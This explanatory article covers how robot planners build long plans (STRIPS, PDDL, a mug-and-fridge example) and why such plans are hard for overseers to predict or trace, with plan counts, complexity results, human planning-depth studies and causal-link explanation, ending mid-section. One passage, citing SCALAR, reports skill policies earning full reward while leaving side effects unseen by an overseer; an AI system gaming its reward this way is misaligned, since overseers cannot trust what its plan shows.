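# Why long-horizon robot plans are harder to trace and predict than short-term actions

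## What is a planning operator, and how does a robot build a long plan?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions before taking them. A planner is a program that receives a description of the current situation, a goal and a list of the actions a robot can take, and looks for a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. Researchers began working on robot planners around 1970, and the basic form of these descriptions has changed little since.

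A single robot action is usually easy to understand. Someone who sees a robot's gripper close around a mug knows what is happening and can usually guess what comes next. A sequence of twenty actions is harder to follow and predict, which is a practical problem for an overseer, a person who must approve, supervise or later account for what a robot does. Part of the difficulty comes from how planners represent actions and join them together.

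### Operators, from STRIPS to PDDL

A planning operator describes a kind of action, with slots for the objects involved. Its preconditions must hold before the robot can take the action, and its effects are what the action makes true or false. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pouring tea from a teapot into a mug, which the robot can do only if it is holding the teapot, and which leaves the mug full. Preconditions and effects consist of predicates, which are properties or relations such as "the fridge is open". Filling the slots with particular objects turns an operator, such as "pick up an object", into a ground action, such as "pick up the mug".

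This form of operator comes from *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), a program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Each operator has a precondition, a list of statements to delete from the program's model of the world, and a list of statements to add. For example, push(k, m, n) moves object k from place m to place n. It requires the robot and the object to both be at m, deletes those two facts, and adds that both are now at n.

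Whatever appears on neither list is assumed to stay the same. An earlier system by Cordell Green, which treated planning as proving a theorem, needed a separate axiom for everything an action left unchanged, such as the positions of objects while the robot moves around them. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) call this difficulty the frame problem in *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the article, and avoid it by listing only changes. This keeps operators short and readable, but the planner can't account for a side effect missing from the lists.

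In 1998 a committee preparing a planning competition wrote a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that different planners could attempt the same problems. In *PDDL*, the language's manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) replaced the delete list with plain negation (an effect can be "not at the table") and allowed richer effects, such as a briefcase's contents moving with it. They meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain, which is what actions are possible and what they do, and deliberately left out advice on which action to use for which goal. An overseer who has read every operator in a PDDL file therefore knows everything the robot could do, according to its model, but not which actions it will choose.

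Most planners support only the STRIPS part of PDDL or a small extension of it, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*. PDDL remains in use in *UniPlan* (2026), a system that plans for mobile robots from images and spoken-style instructions. Its language model trims a reference PDDL file to fit the task, with settings for whether doors matter and whether the robot has two arms.

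### A mug and a fridge

Suppose a one-armed robot is standing at the sink when its owner asks it to put a mug in the fridge and leave the fridge shut. The mug is on the table and the fridge is closed. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes a household robot like this, modelled on real single-arm machines, that cannot open a fridge door while holding a mug.

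Three operators do most of the work:

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| open (container) | robot at the container; container closed; hand empty | container open |
| pick up (object, place) | robot at the place; object at the place; hand empty | robot holding the object; hand not empty; object no longer at the place |
| put in (object, container) | robot at the container; robot holding the object; container open | object in the container; hand empty; robot no longer holding the object |

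Two more complete the set. "Go" changes the robot's location and needs only that the robot be at its starting point. "Close" needs the robot at an open container with its hand empty. The following plan reaches the goal:

1. go from the sink to the fridge
2. open the fridge
3. go from the fridge to the table
4. pick up the mug
5. go from the table to the fridge
6. put the mug in the fridge
7. close the fridge

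A small omission in an operator's description can make a plan fail. The version of "pick up" in the table would let a planner send the robot to take something out of a closed fridge. *Learning Hierarchical Domain Models Through Environment-Grounded Interaction* (2025) reports this failure with a potato. A language model traced the fault to the operator rather than to the way the robot grasped, and added a precondition that if the place can be opened, it must be open.

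Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, set out the standard formal definition. A planning task is a tuple Π = ⟨A, O, I, G⟩:

- A is a finite set of state variables, each true or false. "The fridge is open" is one of them.
- O is a finite set of operators. Their slots are already filled, so each is a ground action.
- I is the initial state, which gives every variable a value.
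- G is the goal condition, which fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rest free.

Each operator o in O is a pair ⟨pre, eff⟩. It is applicable in a state s if every variable in pre has the same value in s. Applying it produces a new state s⟦o⟧, in which the variables in eff take their new values and all others stay the same. A plan of length n is a sequence of operators ⟨o₀, …, oₙ₋₁⟩ that generates states s₀, …, sₙ, where s₀ = I, each oᵢ is applicable in sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ⟦oᵢ⟧, and sₙ satisfies G. The plan space is the set of all plans up to a chosen length, and it can be very large.

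For the mug, G fixes two variables: the mug is in the fridge, and the fridge is not open. The seven steps satisfy the definition of a plan. If the robot picks up the mug before it opens the door, the sequence is no longer a plan, because "open the fridge" is not applicable when the hand is full.

### How a planner finds the sequence

The simplest method searches forwards from the initial state. The planner applies every applicable ground action, then does the same from each resulting state, until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. At the sink, the mug robot has two sensible options, going to the fridge or going to the table, and each leads to further options. Fikes and Nilsson rejected this method as impractical because a robot with many applicable operators would generate far too large a tree of possible situations.

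STRIPS instead identifies the difference between the current situation and the goal, then looks for an operator whose effects would reduce it. In the kitchen, the missing fact is "the mug is in the fridge". "Put in" would make this true, so its preconditions become subgoals: the robot must hold the mug, the fridge must be open, and the robot must be at the fridge. "Pick up" achieves the first subgoal and "open" achieves the second. If the search places "pick up" first, the robot's hand is full and it cannot open the door. It cannot empty its hand either, because the only one of the five operators that does so is "put in", which needs an open container. The search must then backtrack and place "open" before "pick up". The plan also includes closing the door, to satisfy the other half of the goal.

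So the search finds the steps in a different order from the one in which the robot executes them. It found "put in" at the start, although that is the sixth step of the plan, and "open" comes early because of a failed attempt that isn't in the finished list. Fikes and Nilsson make the general point that when the search identifies a relevant operator, nobody yet knows whether it will come first, last or somewhere in between.

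Other planners work differently. Speck and colleagues translate the whole task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond one to one with plans, then pass the formula to general-purpose logic software. The output is still a list of ground actions, but there is no chain of subgoals to inspect afterwards.

### Operators and skills

The search produces a plan, and skills move the robot. A skill is the controller or learned policy that physically carries out a ground action. Fikes and Nilsson warned readers to distinguish operators from what they called action routines. In their own example, STRIPS used its operators to plan climbing onto a box and turning on a light, but the SRI robot had no skills for either action.

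Yang and colleagues also define skills and operators separately. A skill has four components: its slots, the set of states from which it succeeds, the policy that produces the movement, and the set of states that count as success. An operator refers to a skill and adds preconditions and effects expressed as predicates. Its preconditions are therefore a compact approximation of the states from which the skill works. For example, "the fridge is open" describes both a fully open door and a half-open one, but the skill may work only with the first. The operator does not specify grasps or arm paths.

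An operator's listed effects can also differ from what the skill actually does. *SCALAR* (2026), which describes a system that plans with operators and trains a policy for each by trial and error, points out that a skill trained in isolation is rewarded only for the facts it should make true. The policy can earn full reward while using up materials or leaving its surroundings in a poor state for the next step. An overseer reading the plan would not see these side effects, because the plan shows only the effects listed in the operator.

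### What counts as a long horizon

The horizon of a plan is how far ahead it reaches. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes short-horizon tasks, which typically require a single skill, from long-horizon tasks, which typically require coordinating several. Researchers roughly agree on this contrast, but not on the threshold between the two or the unit for measuring a horizon.

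*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, measures task length in subgoals, each a single pick-and-place, and its tasks have from one to ten. By *LADDER*'s count, tasks in LIBERO-Long, an older and widely used benchmark, average 1.6 placements and never exceed two. *AtomicRL* (2026) calls tabletop tasks of four to six "atomic" subtasks long-horizon. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on failure detection, builds tasks of at least eight symbolic subgoals and describes stacking six cubes as 12 pick-and-place actions, two for each cube.

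The mug errand contains one placement, so it has a horizon of one in *LADDER*'s terms, but a horizon of seven if we count ground actions. Counting placements misses the steps most likely to surprise a bystander, such as opening the door and walking away from it, so ground actions are the better unit for questions about oversight. A short-term action is then one ground action, such as "pick up the mug". A horizon of seven is modest and one of twenty is long, but any exact boundary would be arbitrary.

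Longer tasks are also harder for the robot. In *LADDER*'s simulations, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement completed 85.4% of tasks with one subgoal, 26.9% with two and none with five. The benchmark keeps the environment and the size of the objects fixed as tasks get longer, so task length is the most likely cause of the decline. These figures measure only task completion, and a robot that always finishes may still be hard for a person to follow.

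### Traceability and predictability

Following a plan can mean tracing it or predicting it. Traceability is how well a person can link a step, before or after the robot takes it, to the reasons it is in the plan. Predictability is how well a person who knows the goal can say what the robot will do next and later. Understanding the reasons for a step often helps a person guess the next one, so the two tend to go together, but a plan can have one without the other.

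A visitor who knows that the mug is to go in the fridge, but hasn't thought about how many arms the robot has, would find this plan easy to trace but hard to predict. People usually fetch the mug first because they have a second hand for the door, so the visitor would probably expect the robot to do the same. Instead, at step 1 it heads for the fridge with nothing in its hand. Step 3, when it leaves the fridge open, may look like a malfunction. Yet each step has a short explanation. For example, the robot opens the door at step 2 because step 6 needs an open door and its only hand holds the mug from step 4 until step 6.

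If the robot runs the same errand every evening for a month, a resident can learn to recite all seven steps and correctly name the next one each time, without knowing why the door stands open while the robot is across the room. She can predict the robot's actions but can't trace the reasons for them, so her predictions can easily fail when circumstances change. If the robot one day starts with a plate already in its hand, it will need another operator to put the plate down before it can open anything. Someone who knows the reason for the usual order can work this out, but the resident has little basis for predicting it.

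A step may also do nothing to help reach the goal. The light-switch plan that STRIPS found was to go to the box, climb onto it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb onto it again, and turn on the light. The first climb and the descent are unnecessary, since the other four steps form a valid plan without them. Fikes and Nilsson concede that the solution is not optimal and attribute this to the way the search follows one line a long way before trying another. An observer who has watched the program solve this problem once could predict the unnecessary climb the next time, but would find no later step that depends on it.

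## Why is a long plan harder to predict than a single action?

A person predicting a robot's next action has to choose among the few actions it can take at that moment. Each further step she tries to predict multiplies the number of possible sequences, so predicting the next twenty actions means choosing among many more possibilities.

### How the possibilities multiply

Suppose a robot has five operators and works in a room with ten objects. Four of the operators have one slot, so each produces ten ground actions. The fifth has two slots that must hold different objects, so it produces 10 × 9 = 90. The robot therefore has at most 130 ground actions, and preconditions exclude most of them at any moment. If five actions remain applicable at every step, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible five-step sequences and 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible twenty-step sequences. A random guess then has a 1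 in 5 chance of predicting the next action and a 1 in 5²⁰ chance of predicting all twenty.

In general, K options at each of N decisions make Kᴺ possible sequences, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of research on how people plan. Because the number of steps is the exponent, it usually matters more than the number of options. Starting from five options and ten steps, doubling the options multiplies the number of sequences by about a thousand, while doubling the steps multiplies it by nearly ten million.

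Knowing the goal rules out most sequences, but it may leave the order open. If a robot has ten errands and may do them in any order, a person who knows all ten and exactly how the robot performs each one must still predict which of 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders it will follow.

Small errors also accumulate. Suppose a person predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. She gets all of the first five steps right with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and all of the first twenty with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes tend to cluster. A wrong guess about when the robot will do one errand usually means a wrong guess about another. Someone who watches the robot can correct her predictions after each step, but an overseer who has to predict the whole plan before it starts gets no such feedback.

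### Plans that reach the goal

Most sequences of twenty actions don't reach a given goal, so the size of the plan space is the more useful number. For the mug errand, with only the sink, the table and the fridge to move between, exactly one plan has seven steps. Raising the limit to eight steps adds five more plans. Three of them contain a detour, such as going from the fridge to the table by way of the sink. In the other two, the robot finishes the job and then goes to the sink or the table, which the formal definition allows because the mug is still in the fridge and the door is still shut. With a limit of nine steps, there are more than thirty plans.

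Speck and colleagues measured this growth on 1,094 tasks from the International Planning Competitions of 1998 to 2023. For each task, they took a reference length from a public database and from runs of competition-winning planners. They then counted all plans up to 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 times that length. Two existing planners counted plans by listing them. The researchers' own tool, Planalyst, compiles a task's logical formula into a form that lets it count the plans without listing them. Each attempt had 30 minutes and 6 GiB of memory.

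| Length limit (× reference) | Median number of plans | Largest number of plans | Tasks Planalyst counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | over 10² | over 10¹⁵ | 335 |
| 1.1 | over 10⁴ | over 10¹⁵ | 300 |
| 1.2 | over 10⁵ | over 10¹⁵ | 251 |
| 1.3 | over 10⁵ | over 10¹⁸ | 210 |
| 1.4 | over 10⁶ | over 10²¹ | 189 |
| 1.5 | over 10⁶ | over 10²¹ | 170 |

The plan counts cover only tasks that a solver finished, so the medians in different rows come from different sets of tasks. Tasks that drop out as the limit rises probably have more plans than those that remain, so the true growth is probably steeper than the table shows. In Tidybot, a set of 40 tasks about a robot tidying a house, the best solver finished 20 at the reference length and only one at 1.5 times that length.

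However, the larger counts exaggerate how much the plans differ. Many of the extra plans probably contain needless steps, like the mug robot's trip by way of the sink. Speck and colleagues switched off a feature of one planner that discards actions irrelevant to the goal, because a plan with a pointless step is still valid. A person who expects an efficient robot can ignore most of these extra plans. The top row is therefore the most relevant to prediction. Even with few or no spare steps, half the finished tasks had more than a hundred plans.

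### Steps in every plan and steps in only some

Someone who can't name the exact plan may still be able to say which actions it will contain. Speck and colleagues call an operator (their term for a ground action) "cautious" if it appears in every plan within the length limit, and "brave" if it appears in at least one. An operator that is brave but not cautious is a facet, so the planner can choose whether to use it.

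In one example, a researcher has to wake up and give a talk. One plan is to wake up, get ready, go to the conference and give the talk, and the other leaves out getting ready. Waking up, going to the conference and giving the talk are cautious actions because they appear in both plans. Getting ready is a facet because it appears in only one. Continuing to sleep is not a brave action because it appears in neither.

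When the mug robot is limited to seven steps, every action in its plan is cautious and there are no facets. With a limit of eight, there are six plans. All of them include opening the fridge, picking up the mug, putting it inside and closing the door, but all six possible journeys between the three places are now facets. An observer can be certain of the four handling steps and their order, but not of the robot's route.

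Facets are all-or-nothing, so Speck and colleagues also define the probability of an operator as the share of plans that contain it:

P(o) = number of plans that contain o ÷ number of all plans

Getting ready has a probability of 0.5. The mug robot goes directly from the sink to the fridge in five of its six plans, so that trip has a probability of about 0.83. The same calculation works for an operator at a particular position, such as "open the fridge" at step 2. These probabilities give every plan equal weight, so they describe the range of plans available to a planner, not how often a particular planner produces each one.

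Speck and colleagues also measure how much committing to one operator narrows the remaining choices. They define an operator's significance as the fraction of facets that disappear once the plan has to include it. An overseer could use this measure to explore a plan space too large to read, fixing one step at a time and seeing what choices remain. The researchers propose this kind of use but did not test it with people.

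### How hard these questions are to answer

A computer can answer such questions for many tasks, but no known method is fast for all of them. Speck and colleagues classify the questions for plans whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the task description. Deciding whether any plan fits within the limit is NP-complete, which means roughly that an answer is quick to check but may be slow to find. Deciding whether some plan uses a given operator is also NP-complete, and one plan containing the operator is enough to confirm it. Deciding whether every plan uses the operator is coNP-complete, and one plan without it is enough to show that the answer is no. Showing that an operator is a facet takes two plans, one with it and one without, and deciding whether an operator is a facet is NP-complete too.

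Counting plans is harder. It is #P-complete, where #P is a class of problems that ask how many solutions exist. Asking whether an operator has exactly a certain probability is complete for a related class, C₌P, and a computer can answer it by counting twice. It therefore probably takes much less computation to tell an overseer whether the robot could do something on the way than how likely it is to do it.

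These results depend on the limit on plan length. Without that limit, even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each operator has only two preconditions, both positive, and two effects.

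A plan is harder to predict than a single action because it may have to be extremely long. A task with n true-or-false variables has up to 2ⁿ states, so 30 variables allow more than a billion, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. Bylander's algorithm avoids storing such a plan. It searches for a state that could lie halfway, then splits each half the same way until each piece is a single step. This uses little memory but can take an enormous amount of time.

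Much of the difficulty comes from actions that make true facts false. If actions only ever made facts true, no plan would need more steps than there are facts, and deciding whether a plan exists would become NP-complete. Few robot tasks meet this condition, since even picking up a mug makes "hand empty" false.

Bylander also found restrictions that make planning tractable. One is to allow each operator only positive preconditions and a single effect. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, meets this restriction. The planner can always unstack everything and then build the new towers from the table up, which would also be easy for an observer to follow.

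These worst-case results don't show that planning in any particular kitchen is hard, but Bylander found few general conditions that would guarantee it is easy. The classification is still in use, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) starts from it. Bylander also argued that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. If so, a person predicting a robot must rely on something simpler than surveying its plans.

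### What a reasonable observer would expect

People don't treat all plans as equally likely, since they expect a robot to avoid wasted effort. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, describe this expectation with a model of a "noisily rational" robot, which usually takes a cheap plan but sometimes takes a dearer one. The observer gives each plan a probability according to its cost:

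P(plan) = exp(−β × cost of the plan) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over all plans that reach the goal

β measures how strongly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. All plans become equally likely as β approaches zero, and the probability concentrates on the most efficient plan as β grows very large.

Suppose β = 1, the best plan has a cost of 10, and m other plans each have a cost of 11. The factor exp(−10) cancels, and the best plan has probability 1 ÷ (1 + m × e⁻¹). This is 0.73 when m is 1, 0.21 when m is 10, and 0.03 when m is 100. The best plan is always the observer's best guess, about 2.7 times as likely as any other, but that guess is less likely to be right as the number of nearly equal plans grows.

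A stronger belief in efficiency (a higher β) can partly make up for this. To keep the best plan's probability at one half, β must equal the natural logarithm of m, which is 4.6 for a hundred rivals and 13.8 for a million. Fisac and colleagues expect β to fall as tasks become more difficult, which would make long plans even less predictable. If several plans tie for the lowest cost, no value of β can separate them. For example, if all orders of the ten errands cost the same, the observer gives each order a probability of 1 in 3,628,800.

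The same formula applies once the robot has begun. If the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its steps, the cost of the completed steps cancels out, and only the differences between possible continuations matter. After seven of the ten errands, the other three can be done in only six orders. This kind of uncertainty is greatest before the first step, when an overseer has to approve the plan.

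Fisac and colleagues tested the model online with 200 participants. Each saw a map with five or six targets and knew that the robot had to visit them all. Depending on their group, participants watched the robot reach zero, one or two targets, then clicked on the rest in the order they expected it to visit them. The researchers set β to 1 in advance and used travel distance as the cost. The model's probability of a correct prediction correlated strongly with the participants' actual accuracy (r = 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.91).

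This is good evidence that the model can identify which situations people find easy or hard to predict, but the problem tested was small. Six targets allow at most 720 orders, and none of the targets was a precondition for another. The formula also requires a sum over every plan that reaches the goal, which Fisac and colleagues limited to the few lowest-cost plans to save computing time. Finally, it assumes that the observer knows what the robot can do and what each action costs, but people are often wrong about both.

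### How many steps ahead people look

Psychologists have mostly studied how people plan their own moves, but this research gives some idea of how much of a robot's plan a person could work out. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), participants used two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen, and each move brought a gain or a loss. They had to plan two to eight moves, which gave them 4 to 256 possible sequences. They found the best sequence less often as the number of moves increased.

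Participants also tended to stop considering a line of moves as soon as it contained a large loss. In one group, a loss of 70 came just before a gain of 140. Participants could accept the loss when the problem was three moves long. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and missed the gain. A robot's plan may contain similar steps, which look wasteful until they lead to a benefit. An observer who rules out plans in this way would be slow to consider that the mug robot might first walk past the table with an empty hand.

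People seem to accept a slightly worse result in exchange for less thinking. In a five-step problem from a later experiment of this kind, participants preferred a path worth 60 points to the best path, worth 70 (Daniel, 2015, *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*). A planner that always finds the 70-point path would therefore surprise them, even though they had the same information.

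Games allow estimates for longer horizons. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a version of noughts and crosses played on a four-by-nine board, where four in a row wins. They fitted a computer model of search to each person's moves and estimated that people look about four to six moves ahead, counting the opponent's moves. Among 30 participants, planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session over five sessions of practice. It also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

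These depth estimates are probably too high. The first few moves in the model form a concrete plan, but later ones are looser. The model also often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. Adding a rule to end the search earlier, as people seem to do, lowered the estimated depth.

People can plan further ahead when a problem requires it. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, asked 65 people to collect "gems" on a grid without crossing the same point twice. Some problems could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. Participants' first attempts most often matched a planner with the minimum depth the problem needed. As that depth increased, their choices became more erratic and they solved fewer problems. The whole grid was visible and nothing on it changed, which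 makes planning easier than in most kitchens.

The same article summarises classical chess studies, which found that top players look 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most, though one study found an average of 13.8 for grandmasters. A chess move, a gem and a ground action are different units, so these figures don't translate directly into a limit for robot plans. Still, almost all are well below twenty, and they come from people concentrating on a single problem.

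Time is also a constraint. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite brain recordings that suggest a slow form of step-by-step simulation, probably the one people are conscious of, takes about 0.8 seconds per state. At that pace, a person would need 16 seconds to imagine a twenty-step plan and nearly half an hour to imagine a hundred such plans.

Someone predicting a plan must identify the particular sequence of actions the planner has chosen, whereas the planner only needs to find one good sequence. The closest evidence comes from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 314 people saw positions from 41 board games, nearly all unfamiliar, and said where the player was likely to move next. A model that looks at most one step ahead matched their answers better than a model that searches about five steps deep. The one-step model also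 better accounted for how a separate group of 302 novices played.

So these observers predicted novices reasonably well, perhaps because both groups were thinking in the same shallow way. A robot planner isn't limited to shallow thinking. In some positions, the deeper model favoured a few strong moves that Collins and colleagues describe as counter-intuitive to naive players. An action that a robot takes to prepare for something ten steps later may also seem counter-intuitive to an observer. This is an extrapolation, because the study concerned only the next move in competitive games, and nobody in it tried to predict a long sequence of moves by a machine.

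### Bundling steps together

A macro-operator can shorten a plan by bundling several operators into one, with preconditions and effects for the whole bundle. For example, "put away" could combine picking up an object, carrying it to a container and putting it in. With macro-operators, a plan of twenty ground actions might need only five steps.

However, macro-operators give the planner more options at each step. A planner normally adds them to its original operators, which some tasks still need. Macro-operators also tend to have more slots. "Put away" needs an object, a starting place and a container, so ten objects give it up to 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ground versions, compared with 130 for the five original operators combined.

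If the robot with five applicable actions at each step also has five applicable macro-operators, each covering four of the old steps, it has ten options at each step. If a chain of five macro-operators reaches the goal, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible five-step sequences, compared with 9.5 × 10¹³ for twenty steps with the original actions alone. If none of the macro-operators suits the task, the plan still takes twenty steps and there are 10²⁰ sequences, about a million times as many as before. In this example, adding macro-operators reduces the number of sequences only if they shorten the plan to thirteen steps or fewer.

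People also bundle actions. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) found that participants came to favour particular action sequences for reaching subgoals and used each sequence as if it were a single action. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* offers the explanation that a good set of subgoals is one that produces good plans across many tasks without long computation.

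An observer who thinks in bundles has far fewer things to predict. "It will put away the mug, then the plates" is easy to keep in mind and often enough, but it leaves out that the fridge will stand open while the robot crosses the room. Her bundles may also differ from the robot's. Participants in the 2015 experiment each settled on their own sequences, so even two people who had practised the same task might divide it differently.

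### When a long plan is easy to predict

A long plan can still be predictable if preconditions force the order of its steps. Only one next step makes sense at each point, so twenty steps offer no more choice than one. Ten independent errands can be done in 3,628,800 orders. If they form two chains of five, each with a fixed order, the robot can only choose how to interleave the chains, which leaves 252 orders. If every errand depends on the one before, only one order is possible. The mug robot's seven-step plan also has only one possible order, although only someone who knows the robot has a single hand can see why.

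Cost differences can also make a plan easier to predict, as preconditions can. In the earlier example, a hundred rival plans that each cost one unit more than the best plan reduced its probability to 0.03. If they each cost five units more, its probability is 0.60. Fisac and colleagues show a map on which the shortest route starts at a target that leaves the order of three later targets unclear. If the robot starts at a different target, only one short route through the rest remains, and a person can predict all of it. A planner can look for such first moves, at some loss of efficiency.

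A simple rule can also make a very long plan predictable. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With ten discs, the shortest solution has 1,023 moves. The smallest disc moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the three pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disc. Someone who knows this can predict every move as long as the robot keeps to its plan, but would have almost no chance of guessing the order in which it runs ten independent errands.

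## Why is it hard to trace a step in a long plan to its reason?

A finished plan lists what the robot will do, but not what each step is for. To trace a step, an overseer has to find the later steps that depend on it, then the steps that depend on those, until she reaches the goal. She can often do this by eye in a short plan, but in a long one, many unrelated actions may separate a step from those that depend on it.

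### Causal links and threats

A causal link connects a step that makes a condition true (the producer) to a later step that needs that condition (the consumer). *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) writes a link as ⟨producer, fact, consumer⟩. In its example, a robot moves from room L3 to room L1 so it can prepare an object there for grasping, and the linking fact is "the robot is in L1". Austin Tate introduced causal links in the 1970s in a planner called NONLIN. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, McAllester and Rosenblatt later based a simpler algorithm on Tate's procedure.

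A planner that searches forwards has no need to record causal links, but a program can recover them from the finished plan. For each precondition, it looks back for the latest step that made the fact true. If there is no such step, the fact was true at the start. The goal conditions count as the preconditions of an imaginary last step. For the mug errand, this gives:

| Step | What it needs, and the source of each fact |
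|---|---|
| 1. go from the sink to the fridge | robot at the sink (start) |
| 2. open the fridge | robot at the fridge (step 1); fridge closed (start); hand empty (start) |
| 3. go from the fridge to the table | robot at the fridge (step 1) |
| 4. pick up the mug | robot at the table (step 3); mug on the table (start); hand empty (start) |
| 5. go from the table to the fridge | robot at the table (step 3) |
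| 6. put the mug in the fridge | robot at the fridge (step 5); robot holding the mug (step 4); fridge open (step 2) |
| 7. close the fridge | robot at the fridge (step 5); fridge open (step 2); hand empty (step 6) |
| Goal | mug in the fridge (step 6); fridge closed (step 7) |

The plan has 17 links, 10 of which join one step to another. To find out why the robot opens the fridge at step 2, an overseer looks for step 2 in the right-hand column and finds it beside steps 6 and 7. The link to step 6 is useful because it shows that the robot opens the fridge to put the mug inside later. The link to step 7 is also correct, but read the same way, it would mean that the robot opens the fridge in order to close it. Similarly, the link from step 1 to step 3 would mean that the robot goes to the fridge in order to leave it.

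The robot opens the fridge before it fetches the mug, but none of these links connects step 2 to step 4. The order comes from a threat. A step threatens a causal link if it makes the linking fact false and could fall between the producer and the consumer. Picking up the mug makes "hand empty" false, so it threatens the link between the start and "open the fridge". A planner can remove a threat by moving the threatening step before the producer or after the consumer. Nothing can come before the start, and the robot can't free its hand again in time, so it has to open the fridge first.

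Closing the fridge is also a threat, because doing it between steps 2 and 6 would break the link between them. A full explanation of step 2 therefore includes both the link to step 6 and the threat from step 4.

### Longer plans have more links and longer ones

Suppose the robot moves several items from the table to the fridge one at a time, leaving the door open until the end. Each extra item adds four steps. The last column shows the number of different chains of links from step 1 to the goal.

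| Items | Steps | Links between steps | Longest link, in steps | Chains from step 1 to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 23 | 38 | 21 | 62 |
| 10 | 43 | 73 | 41 | 197 |

The number of links grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length, but the number of chains grows faster. With ten items, the plan is about six times as long as the original and has about 25 times as many chains. Opening the fridge at step 2 supports eleven later steps, the last at step 43. To check that nothing breaks that last link, an overseer would have to look at the 40 steps in between.

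A real planner can produce steps that are equally far from their reasons. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the supply within thermal limits during the evening peak. By then the load would be too high to reconfigure the network, so the planner had to make the change hours earlier, when an operator would have seen no sign of the problem.

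Software can do some of this tracing. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, generate explanations from the causal, temporal and hierarchical relations between steps. Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*, build explanation into an assistant that helps people set up a home theatre.

Finding the links is easier than choosing which ones to show. In *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), a language model picks the plan steps relevant to a person's question and combines their execution logs into an explanation. On 180 questions about six plans, it scored 0.91 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both missed and irrelevant steps. Matching by keywords and grammar scored 0.02. In a preliminary study with 30 people, users seemed to prefer these explanations to raw logs and to explanations from the planner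 alone.

### Three different questions

Someone who asks a robot "Why did you do that?" may be asking for a causal link. Fox and colleagues point out that in a long plan, the person may not see which later action the step supports, and "to make that action possible" is a good answer. In a short plan, they are more likely to mean "I would have done something else". They may also want to know why the robot chose the whole plan, which *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) treats as an implicit comparison with all other plans. The alternative a person has in mind, stated or not, is called a foil.

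Causal links can explain why a step is in the plan, but not why the planner didn't use another step or another plan. They describe only one plan, so they don't even show whether other plans could omit the step.

For example, the mug robot could go from the sink to the table, do nothing there, and then go to the fridge and carry on as before. In this eight-step plan, going to the table makes "robot at the table" true, and the trip from the table to the fridge requires it to be true. Every step therefore has a chain of links to the goal, even though going to the table is a pointless detour. An overseer can spot the detour only by comparing this plan with the seven-step one.

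*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a review of explainable robots. It places a system based on causal links among those that explain what a robot is doing and why. Systems that explain why the robot did one thing instead of another belong to a separate, more demanding category, because they have to work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

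In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions about the plans. Of these, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classed 151 (89.9%) as contrastive, meaning that they have the form "why A rather than B?". In 75 of the contrastive questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. In 35 they asked why the robot took one action rather than another, in 17 why an action was missing, and in 24 about order or timing.

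Probably not all of the contrastive questions, which made up 89.9% of the total, need a comparison to answer, since a causal link could answer many of the 75 that asked why an action was there at all. The other 76, or 45% of the total, asked about a different action, order or time, and causal links alone can't answer those.

### Why a record of the search doesn't help

The planner's own records might show why it rejected the alternatives. Many planners search forwards using a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far each state is from the goal. They repeatedly expand the most promising state, which means working out the result of every applicable action. A complete record would list the states expanded, their estimates and how the planner broke ties.

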